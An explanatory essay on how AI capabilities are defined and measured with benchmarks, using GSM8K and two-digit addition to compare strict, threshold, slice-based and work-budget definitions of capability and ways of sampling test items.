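# How AI capabilities are defined and measured with benchmarks

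## What a model does and what a benchmark contains

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items, or a program that generates them, together with a rule for scoring the answers. It is usually meant to measure a capability, which is something a model can do, such as solving arithmetic problems or repairing software. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare methods. Nobody can test a model on every arithmetic problem, so a tester picks some, counts the correct answers and uses that count to estimate how well the model would do on the rest. Judging that estimate requires knowing what the model computes and what the test contains.

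### From tokens to an answer

Most current benchmarks target large language models. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of such a model as a function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A higher score means that a token is more likely to come next. The function itself does not take in or produce text. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine the scores.

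Getting an answer out of it takes more parts. A tokenizer cuts the input text into tokens. A sampling rule then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The usual conversion, called softmax, has a setting named temperature, $T$:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. Take a model partway through a word problem, at "so Jeff gets", and suppose only three tokens are possible: "80" with a score of 4, "20" with 2 and "400" with 1. (The numbers are invented.) At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "80" rises to 98%. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the top token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The program adds the chosen token to the list and calls the function again, repeating until it reaches a stop marker or a length limit. At any temperature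 above 0, the same model can therefore get an item right on one run and wrong on the next.

Products add further layers around this loop. Harding and Sharadin list content filters, developer instructions placed before the user's first message, and outside systems that run code the model has written. Tools fit into the same loop. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early and very simple tool, a calculator. They trained models to put each calculation between special brackets. Whenever a well-formed calculation appeared, ordinary software computed the result and replaced whatever the model would have put after the equals sign. An agent that browses the web or edits files works the same way, but the software it uses can have more serious consequences.

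Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat everything else, including the tokenizer and the sampling rule, as background conditions, because evaluators routinely vary these things while still saying they are testing the same model. This convention is sensible, but no one can get a text answer from the core function alone, so every score on written answers is a score for a model together with some set-up. Outsiders often cannot see the whole set-up of a commercial model.

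### Training and the held-out test set

The parameters get their values in training. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's scores with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this token would score higher. It repeats this on an enormous scale. A model that has completed only this first stage is called a base model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes an openly documented model and compares it with recent base models. Of the base models that scored higher than it, those whose developers gave a figure had trained on 1.7 trillion to 34 trillion tokens. Developers usually then fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific collection of text.

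Testing a model on its own training data shows little about how it will handle new data. A program that had stored 7,500 questions with their answers would score 100% on those questions and might fail on any other. *Dataset splitting*, a page of course notes from the University of Cambridge, explains that the purpose of machine learning is to handle unseen data; if every case were known in advance, a lookup table would be enough. Researchers therefore fit the model's parameters on a training set, compare versions and settings on a development set, and keep a separate test set for the end. The Cambridge notes list use as a fourth phase, after testing.

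### One benchmark taken apart

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Their example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems from Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it equals the one in the key. Exact match was by far the most common metric in the review, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part.

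Hired writers produced the problems, which number about 8,500. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues told the writers not to reuse settings or templates, and measured the similarity between problems to catch those who did. Reuse matters because a test problem that differs from a training problem only in its names and numbers hardly counts as unseen. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any on which the answers disagreed. The training set has about 7,500 problems and the test set has 1,319.

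In one problem, Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the solver must find Jeff's share. The written solution divides 100 by 5 to get Brad's share, 20 dollars, then multiplies by 4 to get Jeff's, 80 dollars. One of OpenAI's 2021 systems gave Brad all 100 dollars and answered 400 for Jeff. The grader checks only the final number, so a solution that reaches 80 through bad reasoning gets full credit.

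The benchmark score is the percentage of correct answers. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026), which reports GSM8K results for a model that answers each problem with a short computer program, writes it out:

$$\text{score}=\frac{100}{1319}\sum_{j=1}^{1319} b_j$$

The term $b_j$ is 1 if the answer to problem $j$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Each problem is therefore worth slightly less than 0.08 percentage points.

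The formula doesn't specify how to find "the answer" in a model's output. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026), the prompt contains five solved problems from the training set, followed by the test problem. The model decodes greedily for at most 1,024 tokens, and the grader takes the number after a marker of four hash signs, which the solved examples also use. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) uses a looser rule, in which the grader takes the last number in the output. If the correct answer is 80 and a model ends with "Jeff gets 80 dollars, which is 60 more than Brad", both graders would mark it wrong, the first because the marker is missing and the second because the last number is 60.

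Some of the items contain errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious ones. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the figure at about 5%. One of their examples is inconsistent about the number of cow stalls, giving ten at the start and twenty at the end. A cleaned version, GSM8K-Platinum, corrects wrong answers in the key and drops flawed or ambiguous problems, leaving 1,209 of the 1,319.

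An early GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the GSM8K training set, solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away. Each written step becomes input for the next, so writing the steps out is part of the computation. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from models of several sizes and estimated that a model fine-tuned this way would need about $10^{16}$ parameters to reach 80%. In *No Second Run* (2026), a base model with about 30 billion parameters, less than 1/300,000 of that number, scores 92.8%. The extrapolation assumed a fixed training recipe, but the recipe has since changed. By early 2025 the strongest models scored near 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K because they could no longer use it to distinguish their models.

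### From one task to any task

The fullest recent account of how benchmarking came to work this way is *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), a book by Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He gives a shorter account in an essay of the same title on the institute's website. The basic recipe, according to the essay, is to split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank the models on the test set, and let their builders compete.

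Hardt traces the practice to the late 1950s, with a lull in the 1970s and a revival in the late 1980s. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), dates the start of the benchmark era to 1987. The two dates are compatible because the later one marks when funders made benchmarks the field's common standard. DARPA, the US military's research agency, pressed for shared datasets, held-out tests and automatic scoring so that rival methods could be compared directly. DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark showed that the most advanced AI could not beat plain statistical methods, and funding dried up, according to John Pavlus's interview with Hardt in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Money and attention returned after a neural network with eight layers won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an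 image-classification benchmark, in 2012.

Throughout this period, each benchmark tested one task, and builders trained their systems for that task. The standard small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A builder trains a classifier on some of the images and tests it on others from the same collection. Current methods get about 99.87% right, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Such a score supports the narrow and fairly secure conclusion that the classifier will classify more digits of this kind about as well.

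Hardt's essay reports that models' accuracy on one dataset did not carry over to another, even a similar one, but their ranking mostly did. Researchers built a dataset of ImageNet's size from noisy web images, making it deliberately different from ImageNet. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as before. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers put their test sets on the internet when, according to statistical theory, they should have locked them away.

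Language models changed both what a model does and what a benchmark contains. They train on vast collections of web text, and a user can prompt them to attempt almost any task. Most datasets that researchers now use to evaluate them have no training set, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on model evaluation. The use of GSM8K shows the change. In 2021, its score measured how well a model solved new problems after training on 7,500 similar ones. Today, the prompt typically includes five examples or none, and people read the score as evidence about mathematical reasoning in general.

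That reading draws a stronger conclusion from the same 1,319 problems, which raises two difficulties. First, nobody outside the developer, and sometimes nobody inside, knows what the model was trained on. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) ran a memorisation check on four small open models and flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of the GSM8K problems it sampled, depending on the model. The same check flagged none on a version with redefined arithmetic operators. Second, a model may have been trained on the same type of problem, even if it was not trained on these ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that this distorts comparisons between models, though it does not regard it as cheating. Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before the test, which in effect brings back the training set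 that general-purpose testing had dropped.

The other difficulty would remain even if every test item were new. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to exhibit everything in the world. They argue that any collection of items is finite and specific, so it cannot represent "language understanding" in general. They accept that benchmarks are useful but object to the claims people base on them. The objection seems right for GSM8K. Its problems are short, written in English without diagrams, and solvable with the four basic arithmetic operations, while "multi-step mathematical reasoning" also includes geometry proofs. But we can still define a range of inputs narrower than "reasoning" and wider than the test set, and ask what the score implies about that range.

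### Three quantities behind one percentage

A figure such as 92.8% can mean three different things, and much of the trouble with benchmark scores comes from confusing them. First, it is the share of 1,319 particular problems that a model answered correctly under particular test conditions. If the answer key is sound, the score in this sense is close to a plain fact.

Then there is the expected score over the intended inputs. Call the intended range of problems, with the frequency of each kind, $D$, and let $s(x)$ be 1 when the model solves problem $x$ and 0 when it does not. The quantity is the average of $s(x)$ over problems drawn from $D$:

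$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[s(x)]$$

For GSM8K, $D$ might be all the word problems that the same writers could have produced under the same instructions. Nobody observes the average over $D$, and the test score only estimates it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the test score benchmark accuracy and the average over $D$ generalized accuracy. It adds that evaluators often report an average without saying which of the two they mean, although the uncertainty of each is calculated differently.

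A model's performance in use is also distinct from its expected score over $D$. Pupils who bring homework to a tutoring program mistype numbers, leave out half the question and ask follow-ups, and the program succeeds if they learn something. Because both the inputs and the measure of success are different, even a perfect estimate of the expected score would not show how well the program tutors. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University point to a growing number of field reports in which AI agents did worse in deployment than their benchmark results had suggested. In their own study, they scored 14 leading models on twelve measures of reliability over more than 500 benchmark runs. They call the findings preliminary but consistent with the field reports. Because the study also relied on benchmarks, the direct evidence of a gap comes from the field reports.

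## Defining a capability as a learned mapping

An average over an intended range of problems is meaningful only after someone specifies the range and the correct answer to each problem in it. On one common view, those two choices are enough to define a capability as a mapping from inputs to correct outputs that a model has learned over some range of inputs. A mapping is a rule that assigns an output to each input. For example, two-digit addition maps the pair (23, 34) to 57. The input domain is the set of inputs over which someone claims the capability.

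This view has competitors, and the field has not settled on any of them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers come to different conclusions about what language models can do depending on the samples they test. It describes several ways to make the notion rigorous. One of them, which it calls the domain conceptualization, is the mapping view in its barest form:

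$$f|_A \approx g$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the mapping and $A$ is the domain. The model has capability $g$ over $A$ if it gives roughly the same outputs as $g$ on inputs from $A$. The word "roughly" leaves open how many errors the model can make and still have the capability.

### A definition that allows no errors

A 2023 paper on how fine-tuning changes a model's capabilities closes that gap by allowing none. It divides every input $x$ into a part $x_i$, which identifies the capability that the model should use, and a part $x_d$, which holds the data. In "What is 23 + 34?", the request for a sum is $x_i$ and the two numbers are $x_d$. A capability $C$ has a map $f_C$ from data to outputs and a sub-domain $X_C$, which contains all the inputs whose identifier calls for $C$. A model $M$ with $L$ layers possesses $C$ if

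$$\exists\,\ell\le L:\quad \mathrm{Read}_\ell(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)\quad\text{for all } x\in X_C$$

A layer is one stage of the model's calculation, and it produces a long list of numbers. A linear readout of layer $\ell$, written $\mathrm{Read}_\ell$, predicts the output from weighted sums of these numbers, using weights that researchers fit on example data. The model has the capability $C$ if a linear readout of some layer gives the correct output for every input that calls for $C$.

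Because the readout can use an inner layer, a model can have a capability that its answers do not show. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse all arithmetic questions. The model would score zero on an arithmetic benchmark that grades only written answers, but it may still compute each sum at a middle layer. The paper's experiments suggest that fine-tuning usually leaves such capabilities in place.

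The readout has to be simple, because a complex one might compute the answer itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes this point about a related definition, that of a network containing a model of the world. If the function that reads the layer is extremely complex, it is unclear what its success reveals about the network. Restricting the readout to weighted sums generally helps, including for multiplication, but it doesn't help for addition, because the sum of two numbers is itself a weighted sum of them. A layer that only stored 23 and 34 as separate quantities would pass, even though the model had not added them.

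The paper illustrates why domains matter with an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds numbers from 0 to 255, each written with eight binary digits. The circuit can add only 8-bit numbers, though people often say simply that it can add. Given larger numbers, it overflows and returns a wrong answer that looks like any other number. Even the 8-bit domain may be too wide. If the output also has just eight digits, 200 + 100 comes out as 44, because 300 needs a ninth digit, worth 256, which the circuit drops. Just over half of the possible input pairs (32,896 of 65,536) have sums that fit. We could equally well describe the circuit as adding modulo 256, which means keeping the remainder after division by 256, and then it is right on all 65,536 pairs.

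The same behaviour therefore fits several mappings, and "it can add" is true or false only relative to a domain. For example, a program that always answers 57 matches addition on the 38 pairs of two-digit numbers that sum to 57. If testers could pick the domain after seeing the answers, they could credit any system with any capability on the inputs it happened to get right. A capability claim has to name its domain in advance, for reasons that do not depend on the model's results.

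### An expected score above a threshold

Language models rarely get every input right, so the strict definition denies them most of the capabilities that people credit them with. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a more forgiving one. They propose the Master Key Hypothesis, which holds that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations and that researchers can transfer this direction to another model. To test the hypothesis, they need to say when a capability is present. Their condition for a capability $\psi$ is

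$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q,\;p\sim \mathcal{P}_M}\left[m_\psi(M;q,p)\right]\ge\tau$$

A query $q$, such as the pair (23, 34), comes from a distribution $Q$. A prompt $p$, such as a set of instructions, comes from a distribution $\mathcal{P}_M$. The metric $m_\psi$ scores the result, for instance with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The capability is present if the average score stays significantly above a baseline $\tau$ even when the wording of queries and prompts changes slightly.

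The left side is the expected score over both the intended inputs and the prompts. The choice of prompts can determine whether a model counts as having the capability. In their experiments, Qwen1.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, solved 9.2% of the GSM8K problems when the prompt asked for only the final answer and 64.4% when the prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning. If $\mathcal{P}_M$ contains the two prompts in equal parts, the expected score is 36.8%. With a threshold of 50%, the step-by-step prompt would have to make up about 74% of the mixture for this model to count as able to solve grade-school word problems.

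Balasubramanian and colleagues distinguish latent capabilities, which the right prompt or an intervention on the activations can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. But they deliberately keep the definition vague, and they later call it incomplete because stability across prompts did not fully explain which capabilities they could transfer.

Without the threshold, capability is a plain average, which is how most benchmarks treat it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, trace the practice to classical test theory, a model of human exams from the early twentieth century in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error. Their main objection is that evaluators leave the theory unstated, even though other theories, such as those that infer a latent ability, can lead to different conclusions from the same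 answers. They also doubt that a language model's errors are random in the way the theory requires, since performance shifts systematically with phrasing, sampling settings and context. Averaging over prompts partly addresses this, provided the prompts resemble the ones people will use.

The choice of $\tau$ depends on how the model will be used, and the mathematics does not determine it. A model that adds correctly 95% of the time might be good enough to suggest answers that a person will check, but it would be too unreliable to run a payroll.

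### Two-digit addition under both definitions

Harding and Sharadin use the addition of positive two-digit integers as a running example. There are 90 such integers, from 10 to 99, so the domain has 8,100 ordered pairs, few enough to work through completely. The prompt is "What is $x$ + $y$?", and an answer succeeds if it equals $x+y$.

Four hypothetical systems can be compared by their final answers alone. The first is a table that stores all 8,100 sums. The second adds every pair correctly except one. The third adds each column correctly but never carries the 1 from the units to the tens, so it gives 47 for 28 + 29. The fourth always answers 57.

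| System | Correct pairs | Strict definition | Threshold 90% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 8,100 (100%) | yes | yes | yes |
| One error | 8,099 (99.99%) | no | yes | yes |
| Never carries | 4,455 (55%) | no | no | yes |
| Always 57 | 38 (0.5%) | no | no | no |

The strict definition puts a system that makes one error in the same class as a system that ignores the question, which is hard to defend. The threshold definition avoids this, but a 50% threshold credits a system with addition even if it fails every sum that needs a carry from the units. The strict definition is more useful here if we narrow the domain. It is exactly true that this system possesses addition on all pairs whose units digits sum to 9 or less, whereas a score of 55% doesn't show which sums it gets wrong.

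The percentages also hold only if every pair is equally common. If the queries were prices that all end in 9, every pair would need a carry and the third system would score zero. If they were multiples of ten, it would score 100%. The threshold definition therefore has to specify how often each kind of input occurs (the input distribution) as well as the domain, whereas the strict definition has to specify only the domain.

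A threshold on the expected score is more useful than a strict definition when the domain is large. There are about $8.1\times10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit integers, too many to check, so a tester could refute a strict claim about them with one error but could never confirm it. The tester could still estimate an expected score from a sample. For integers of any length, the strict definition stops being useful for language models, because most have a maximum input length and will fail on numbers too long to fit.

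### Trying, slices and work

The complete table gets full marks under every column, which may seem wrong for a system that does no calculating. Harding and Sharadin address a version of this worry, starting from the definition they believe machine-learning practitioners mostly use. On this definition, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds across the relevant queries under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt. Qwen1.5-7B therefore gets credit for its 64.4% however badly it does with other prompts, because a model can have an ability and fail to show it.

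They object that a model can meet this definition by coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without having added anything. They therefore add a condition. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They call this "trying", without meaning that the model has intentions, and propose a test for it that involves changing the input.

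This conditional analysis can give a very different number from an expected score. Suppose a model refuses 30% of addition queries and answers 95% of the others correctly. Its expected score is 66.5%, but the conditional analysis doesn't count refusals as attempts, so it gives 95%. That figure seems better for judging what the model could do if someone removed the refusals, but worse for people who need to use the model as it is now.

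The two views differ less over memorisation than one might expect. In another of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a man named Kevin distinguishes Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised only the vases in the test, his success shows nothing about his ability to detect forgeries. But they accept that if he had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, the table of all 8,100 sums can do two-digit addition, while a table of 500 sums cannot. They also note that one can think of a capability as an abstract mapping whose domain is the set of queries, and that this suits some capabilities better than others.

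They argue separately that benchmarks cannot be part of the definition. A benchmark fixes one dataset and one metric, and what people want from a model in use will differ from both. Most capabilities have no benchmark, yet people still have reasonable grounds for saying that models have them. Some capabilities, such as making new mathematical discoveries, writing beautiful poetry or organising one particular person's calendar, may never have a widely accepted benchmark. The mapping view is compatible with this argument, because a domain and a rule for correct outputs can exist without anyone having drawn test items from them. However, the argument rules out defining mathematical reasoning as whatever GSM8K measures.

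Engineers need a definition that helps them find out what went wrong. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) define a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test samples, which they call slices. Samples belong to the same slice if they share the information the model must work from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. Under this definition, a single failure is weak evidence of a capability or its absence, and so is a benchmark's overall score, since one benchmark can mix many slices. The system that never carries would always solve one slice and never solve another.

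Li and colleagues' own example is a model that could still map problems to answers but had lost the separate ability to stop writing. After further training, its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost 47%, to 25.14. The drop looked like a loss of reasoning ability, but the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because the training code had been ignoring errors on the marker that ends an output. When Li and colleagues corrected this without changing the training data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the further training.

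The slice account is a loose definition. It sets no threshold for how stable a pattern must be, and different teams could choose different features and get different slices. It is still useful because it shows how to divide a domain finely enough that an average does not hide a consistent failure.

None of these definitions limits how much computation a system may use. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines capability as the set of targets that a system can reach within stated work budgets and input bounds. A target is a required level of performance on a task. The system can reach it if

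$$w(\lambda)\le b$$

where $w(\lambda)$ is the least work that suffices when the system receives at most $\lambda$ symbols of extra input, and $b$ is the work budget. What counts as work is up to the evaluator, who must fix a rule before comparing systems.

Two models that can both produce a correct answer may differ greatly in how much work they need to do so. Sunehag compares two models whose attempts each take $c$ units of work. One succeeds on 10% of attempts and the other on 40%. For a 90% chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts, the weaker model needs $1-0.9^k\ge0.9$, which means 22 attempts, or $22c$ units of work. The stronger needs $1-0.6^k\ge0.9$, which means 5 attempts, or $5c$. If the system can recognise a correct answer, both models can meet this target, but only the stronger can do so within $10c$ units of work.

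The input bound is necessary because hints in the input can reduce the computation a program needs. In another of Sunehag's examples, a program searches for a particular string of $n$ binary digits by testing candidates in order. If the target comes last, the program needs $2^n$ tests, and each correct leading digit given as a hint halves that number. For $n=20$, it needs 1,048,576 tests without hints and 1,024 with ten digits given.

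Limiting the input solves a problem for any definition that requires only that some favourable prompt exist. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs, so the strategy could calculate $x+y$ itself and write the sum into the prompt. They could rule this out on the ground that the model would be copying, but a tight input limit also rules it out, because it leaves no room for the answer. The mapping view should include both of Sunehag's limits, on input and on work, in the test conditions. Without a limit on work, a system that can check its own guesses could solve almost anything by trying every possibility.

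### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that systems have skills, but that these should not be treated as intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. Skill is only the output of this process. A system can become highly skilled while hardly generalising if its developer can supply unlimited prior knowledge or training data.

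The complete table of two-digit sums is an extreme case, because it gives the right answer to every two-digit addition problem but has no entry for 100 + 100. A pupil who learned to carry by practising a few dozen sums can also add three-digit numbers, even if she makes more mistakes than the table on two-digit ones.

On the mapping view, both can do two-digit addition, and the table does it better. That seems correct, and it is consistent with Chollet's definition, which concerns a different quantity. Sunehag relates that quantity to the resources needed to acquire a capability, as distinct from those needed to use one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. Skill is what matters to someone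 who wants sums done. But someone who wants to predict how a model will handle a task unlike anything in its training needs to know something closer to Chollet's quantity, which a high score in a familiar domain does not provide.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

Most useful tasks, unlike addition, allow more than one correct output. A theorem may have many valid proofs, and programmers can write the same function in many ways. The mapping view can handle such tasks by assigning to each input $x$ a set $F(x)$ of acceptable outputs and counting the model's output as correct if it is in that set. Where quality comes in degrees, the set can contain every output that reaches a required level, as in Sunehag's formalism.

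The drawback is that usually nobody can write down the full set of correct answers, which affects training as well as testing. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies this problem within probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of which classes of mappings a learner can acquire from finitely many examples. A mathematician's proof, for example, shows the learner one correct answer but not the others. In the ordinary theory, where each input has one correct answer, whether learning is possible depends on the class of candidate mappings. When an input may have up to $\ell$ correct answers and each example reveals only one, it depends instead on the intersections of at most $\ell+1$ candidates, meaning the answers that all of those candidates accept. A model can therefore learn to give acceptable answers even if nobody has specified the full mapping,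 and a tester needs some way to recognise acceptable answers that nobody wrote down beforehand.

Sets of acceptable answers also discard information. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes two models that are correct equally often. One stays close to a standard answer, while the other moves between several quite different but acceptable answers. Both get the same right-or-wrong score, but a company that wants consistent replies to its customers would prefer the first. A graded score can preserve some of this difference, but someone has to decide what the grades mean.

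Researchers also cannot apply the strict definition directly when many outputs would be correct, because it requires them to fit a linear readout that predicts a particular output. They could choose one of the correct outputs arbitrarily, or have the readout predict something simpler, such as whether a proposed proof is valid. But recognising a valid proof is a different capability from producing one.

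### Agents that act over many steps

An agent that repairs software reads files, makes changes, runs tests and responds to the results. To describe this as a mapping, we treat the history of the interaction so far as the input and the next action, or a probability for each possible action, as the output. This mapping is the agent's policy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by describing a task as typically a mapping from an input space to an output space or an action space.

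That description is general enough to cover any agent, but it provides no answer key for individual actions. Opening a particular file is usually neither correct nor incorrect in itself, since its value depends on what the agent does next. A tester can avoid this problem by grading only the final result, treating the whole episode as one mapping from a starting task to an end state. The mapping then includes everything the environment does along the way. If a website is slow or a software library changes, the same policy may get a different result, and the tester cannot tell from the score whether the policy or the environment was responsible.

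Grading individual steps is not a good substitute for grading the whole sequence, because it doesn't measure whether an agent can recover from mistakes. If an agent chooses well 99% of the time, each choice is independent, and it can never repair a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. An agent with the same accuracy per step that notices and undoes its mistakes could complete nearly all such tasks.

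Testers also have less control over the inputs when they test agents. Every model gets the same problems on GSM8K, but two agents that start on the same repair task may open different files and face different histories from then on. The tester can choose how often each starting task occurs, and the agents' actions determine most of what follows. If an agent avoids difficult situations, the test will not show how it handles them. The tester also cannot cover all the possibilities in advance. If ten actions are available at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of twenty actions.

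### Learning within the prompt

Language models can follow rules that first appear in a prompt, although the phrase "learned mapping" suggests a mapping that was fixed when training ended. Suppose a user invents an operation ⊕, gives the examples 2 ⊕ 3 = 6 and 4 ⊕ 4 = 9, and asks a model for 5 ⊕ 7. The model might answer 13, because adding the two numbers and then adding 1 fits both examples. It would be odd to say either that the model learned ⊕ in training or that it cannot do the problem.

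Under the mapping view, the examples in a prompt can count as part of the input. The model's parameters do not change while it reads the prompt, so in training it learned a mapping from examples and a question to an answer. The definition by Balasubramanian and colleagues already allows for this, since their prompts may contain instructions, a few demonstrations or both.

This keeps the definition but changes the capability from computing ⊕ to inferring a rule from examples and applying it. The domain now includes every rule that somebody might illustrate, a set much harder to delimit than pairs of integers. The correct answer also becomes less certain. If the prompt gave only the first example, 2 ⊕ 3 = 6, then ⊕ could also be multiplication, and 35 would be as defensible as 13. The tester would have to declare one rule the intended one or accept both answers.

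Help in the input also makes it harder to tell how much of a success is due to the model. Sunehag treats such help as assistance and uses "learning" only when earlier work leaves something in the system's retained state that makes later tasks require fewer resources. On his account, a model that needs five worked examples and one that needs none differ in capability when the limit on input size leaves no room for examples, but may be equal when the limit is larger. A claim about what a model can do should therefore state how many examples the model received.

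Counting examples as input lets a benchmark measure something close to Chollet's quantity. If each item is a small learning problem, the number of examples a model needs roughly measures how efficiently it acquires a skill, at least within a single prompt. Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, has items of this type. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid.

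## Choosing the inputs to test

Two-digit addition has only 8,100 possible questions, so a tester could ask them all. Most capabilities have far more possible questions, and the tester has to choose a few hundred or a few thousand of them. The choice determines what the score can show, because a weakness lowers the score only if some of the chosen questions expose it.

### From a capability to a list of items

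Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can answer customers' questions about their bills. The tester first states the domain, for instance emails in English, each about one account, with that account's records attached. The result will not support claims about phone calls or other languages, because they fall outside this domain. The tester then divides the domain into kinds of input that a model might handle differently, such as requests to explain a charge, refund requests and disputed debts, and gives each kind a weight. If last year's emails were 60% explanations, 30% refunds and 10% disputes, those are the natural weights for a claim about the average email. After setting the weights, the tester draws items of each kind.

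With $K$ kinds, weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, and an average score $\bar{s}_k$ on the items of kind $k$, the overall estimate is

$$\hat{s}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar{s}_k$$

If the model scores 95% on explanations, 80% on refunds and 40% on disputes, the estimate is 85%. With equal weights it would be about 72%. A plain average weights each kind by its number of items, even if the benchmark's makers never mention weights. The three separate scores are also worth publishing, since a company that loses most of its money on disputes will care more about the 40% than about either average.

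Categories that seem natural to people may not separate inputs that are easy for a model from those that are hard. NIST's *New Report* describes an analysis of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Subject mattered more, with chemistry questions harder for the models than physics or biology questions. For these models, a tester would probably have learned more by dividing the questions by subject than by the writers' labels.

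### Five ways to draw a sample

We know exactly which pairs the system from the previous section adds correctly. It never carries, so it is right only on the 55% of pairs that need no carry from the units. If five testers each chose 100 pairs by a different method, they would get very different scores.

| Method | How the tester picks 100 pairs | Score | What the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
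| Random | Draws from all 8,100 pairs with equal chances | Usually 45% to 65% | An estimate of the average over the domain |
| Stratified | Draws 55 at random from pairs without a carry and 45 from pairs with one | 55% | The same estimate with less luck involved, and a score for each kind |
| Targeted | Deliberately picks 80 pairs with a carry and 20 without | 20% | A finding about carrying, but no average over the domain |
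| Criterion | Sets a rule, such as "both numbers are multiples of 5", and draws from the pairs that meet it | About 75% | A claim about inputs that meet the rule |
| Convenience | Copies sums from a workbook for pupils who have not yet learned to carry | 100% | A claim about those sums |

Targeted sampling is a good way to look for weaknesses, and the 20% is misleading only if someone reads it as an average. If the tester picked pairs at random within each kind and recorded which ones needed a carry, the formula above gives the average: 0.55 × 100% + 0.45 × 0% = 55%. The workbook score can't be corrected this way because the workbook contains no sums with a carry.

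Drawing a random sample requires a complete list of possible inputs, which doesn't exist for most capabilities. For example, one benchmark tests whether models can rewrite informal text as academic prose. Bean and colleagues class it as randomly sampled, but its informal text comes from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. Its scores therefore support a conclusion about text in that database, which is probably not typical of informal English. Similarly, hired writers produced the problems in GSM8K, and nobody drew them from a list of all grade-school word problems. Anyone who treats them as a random sample is assuming that they are representative of such problems.

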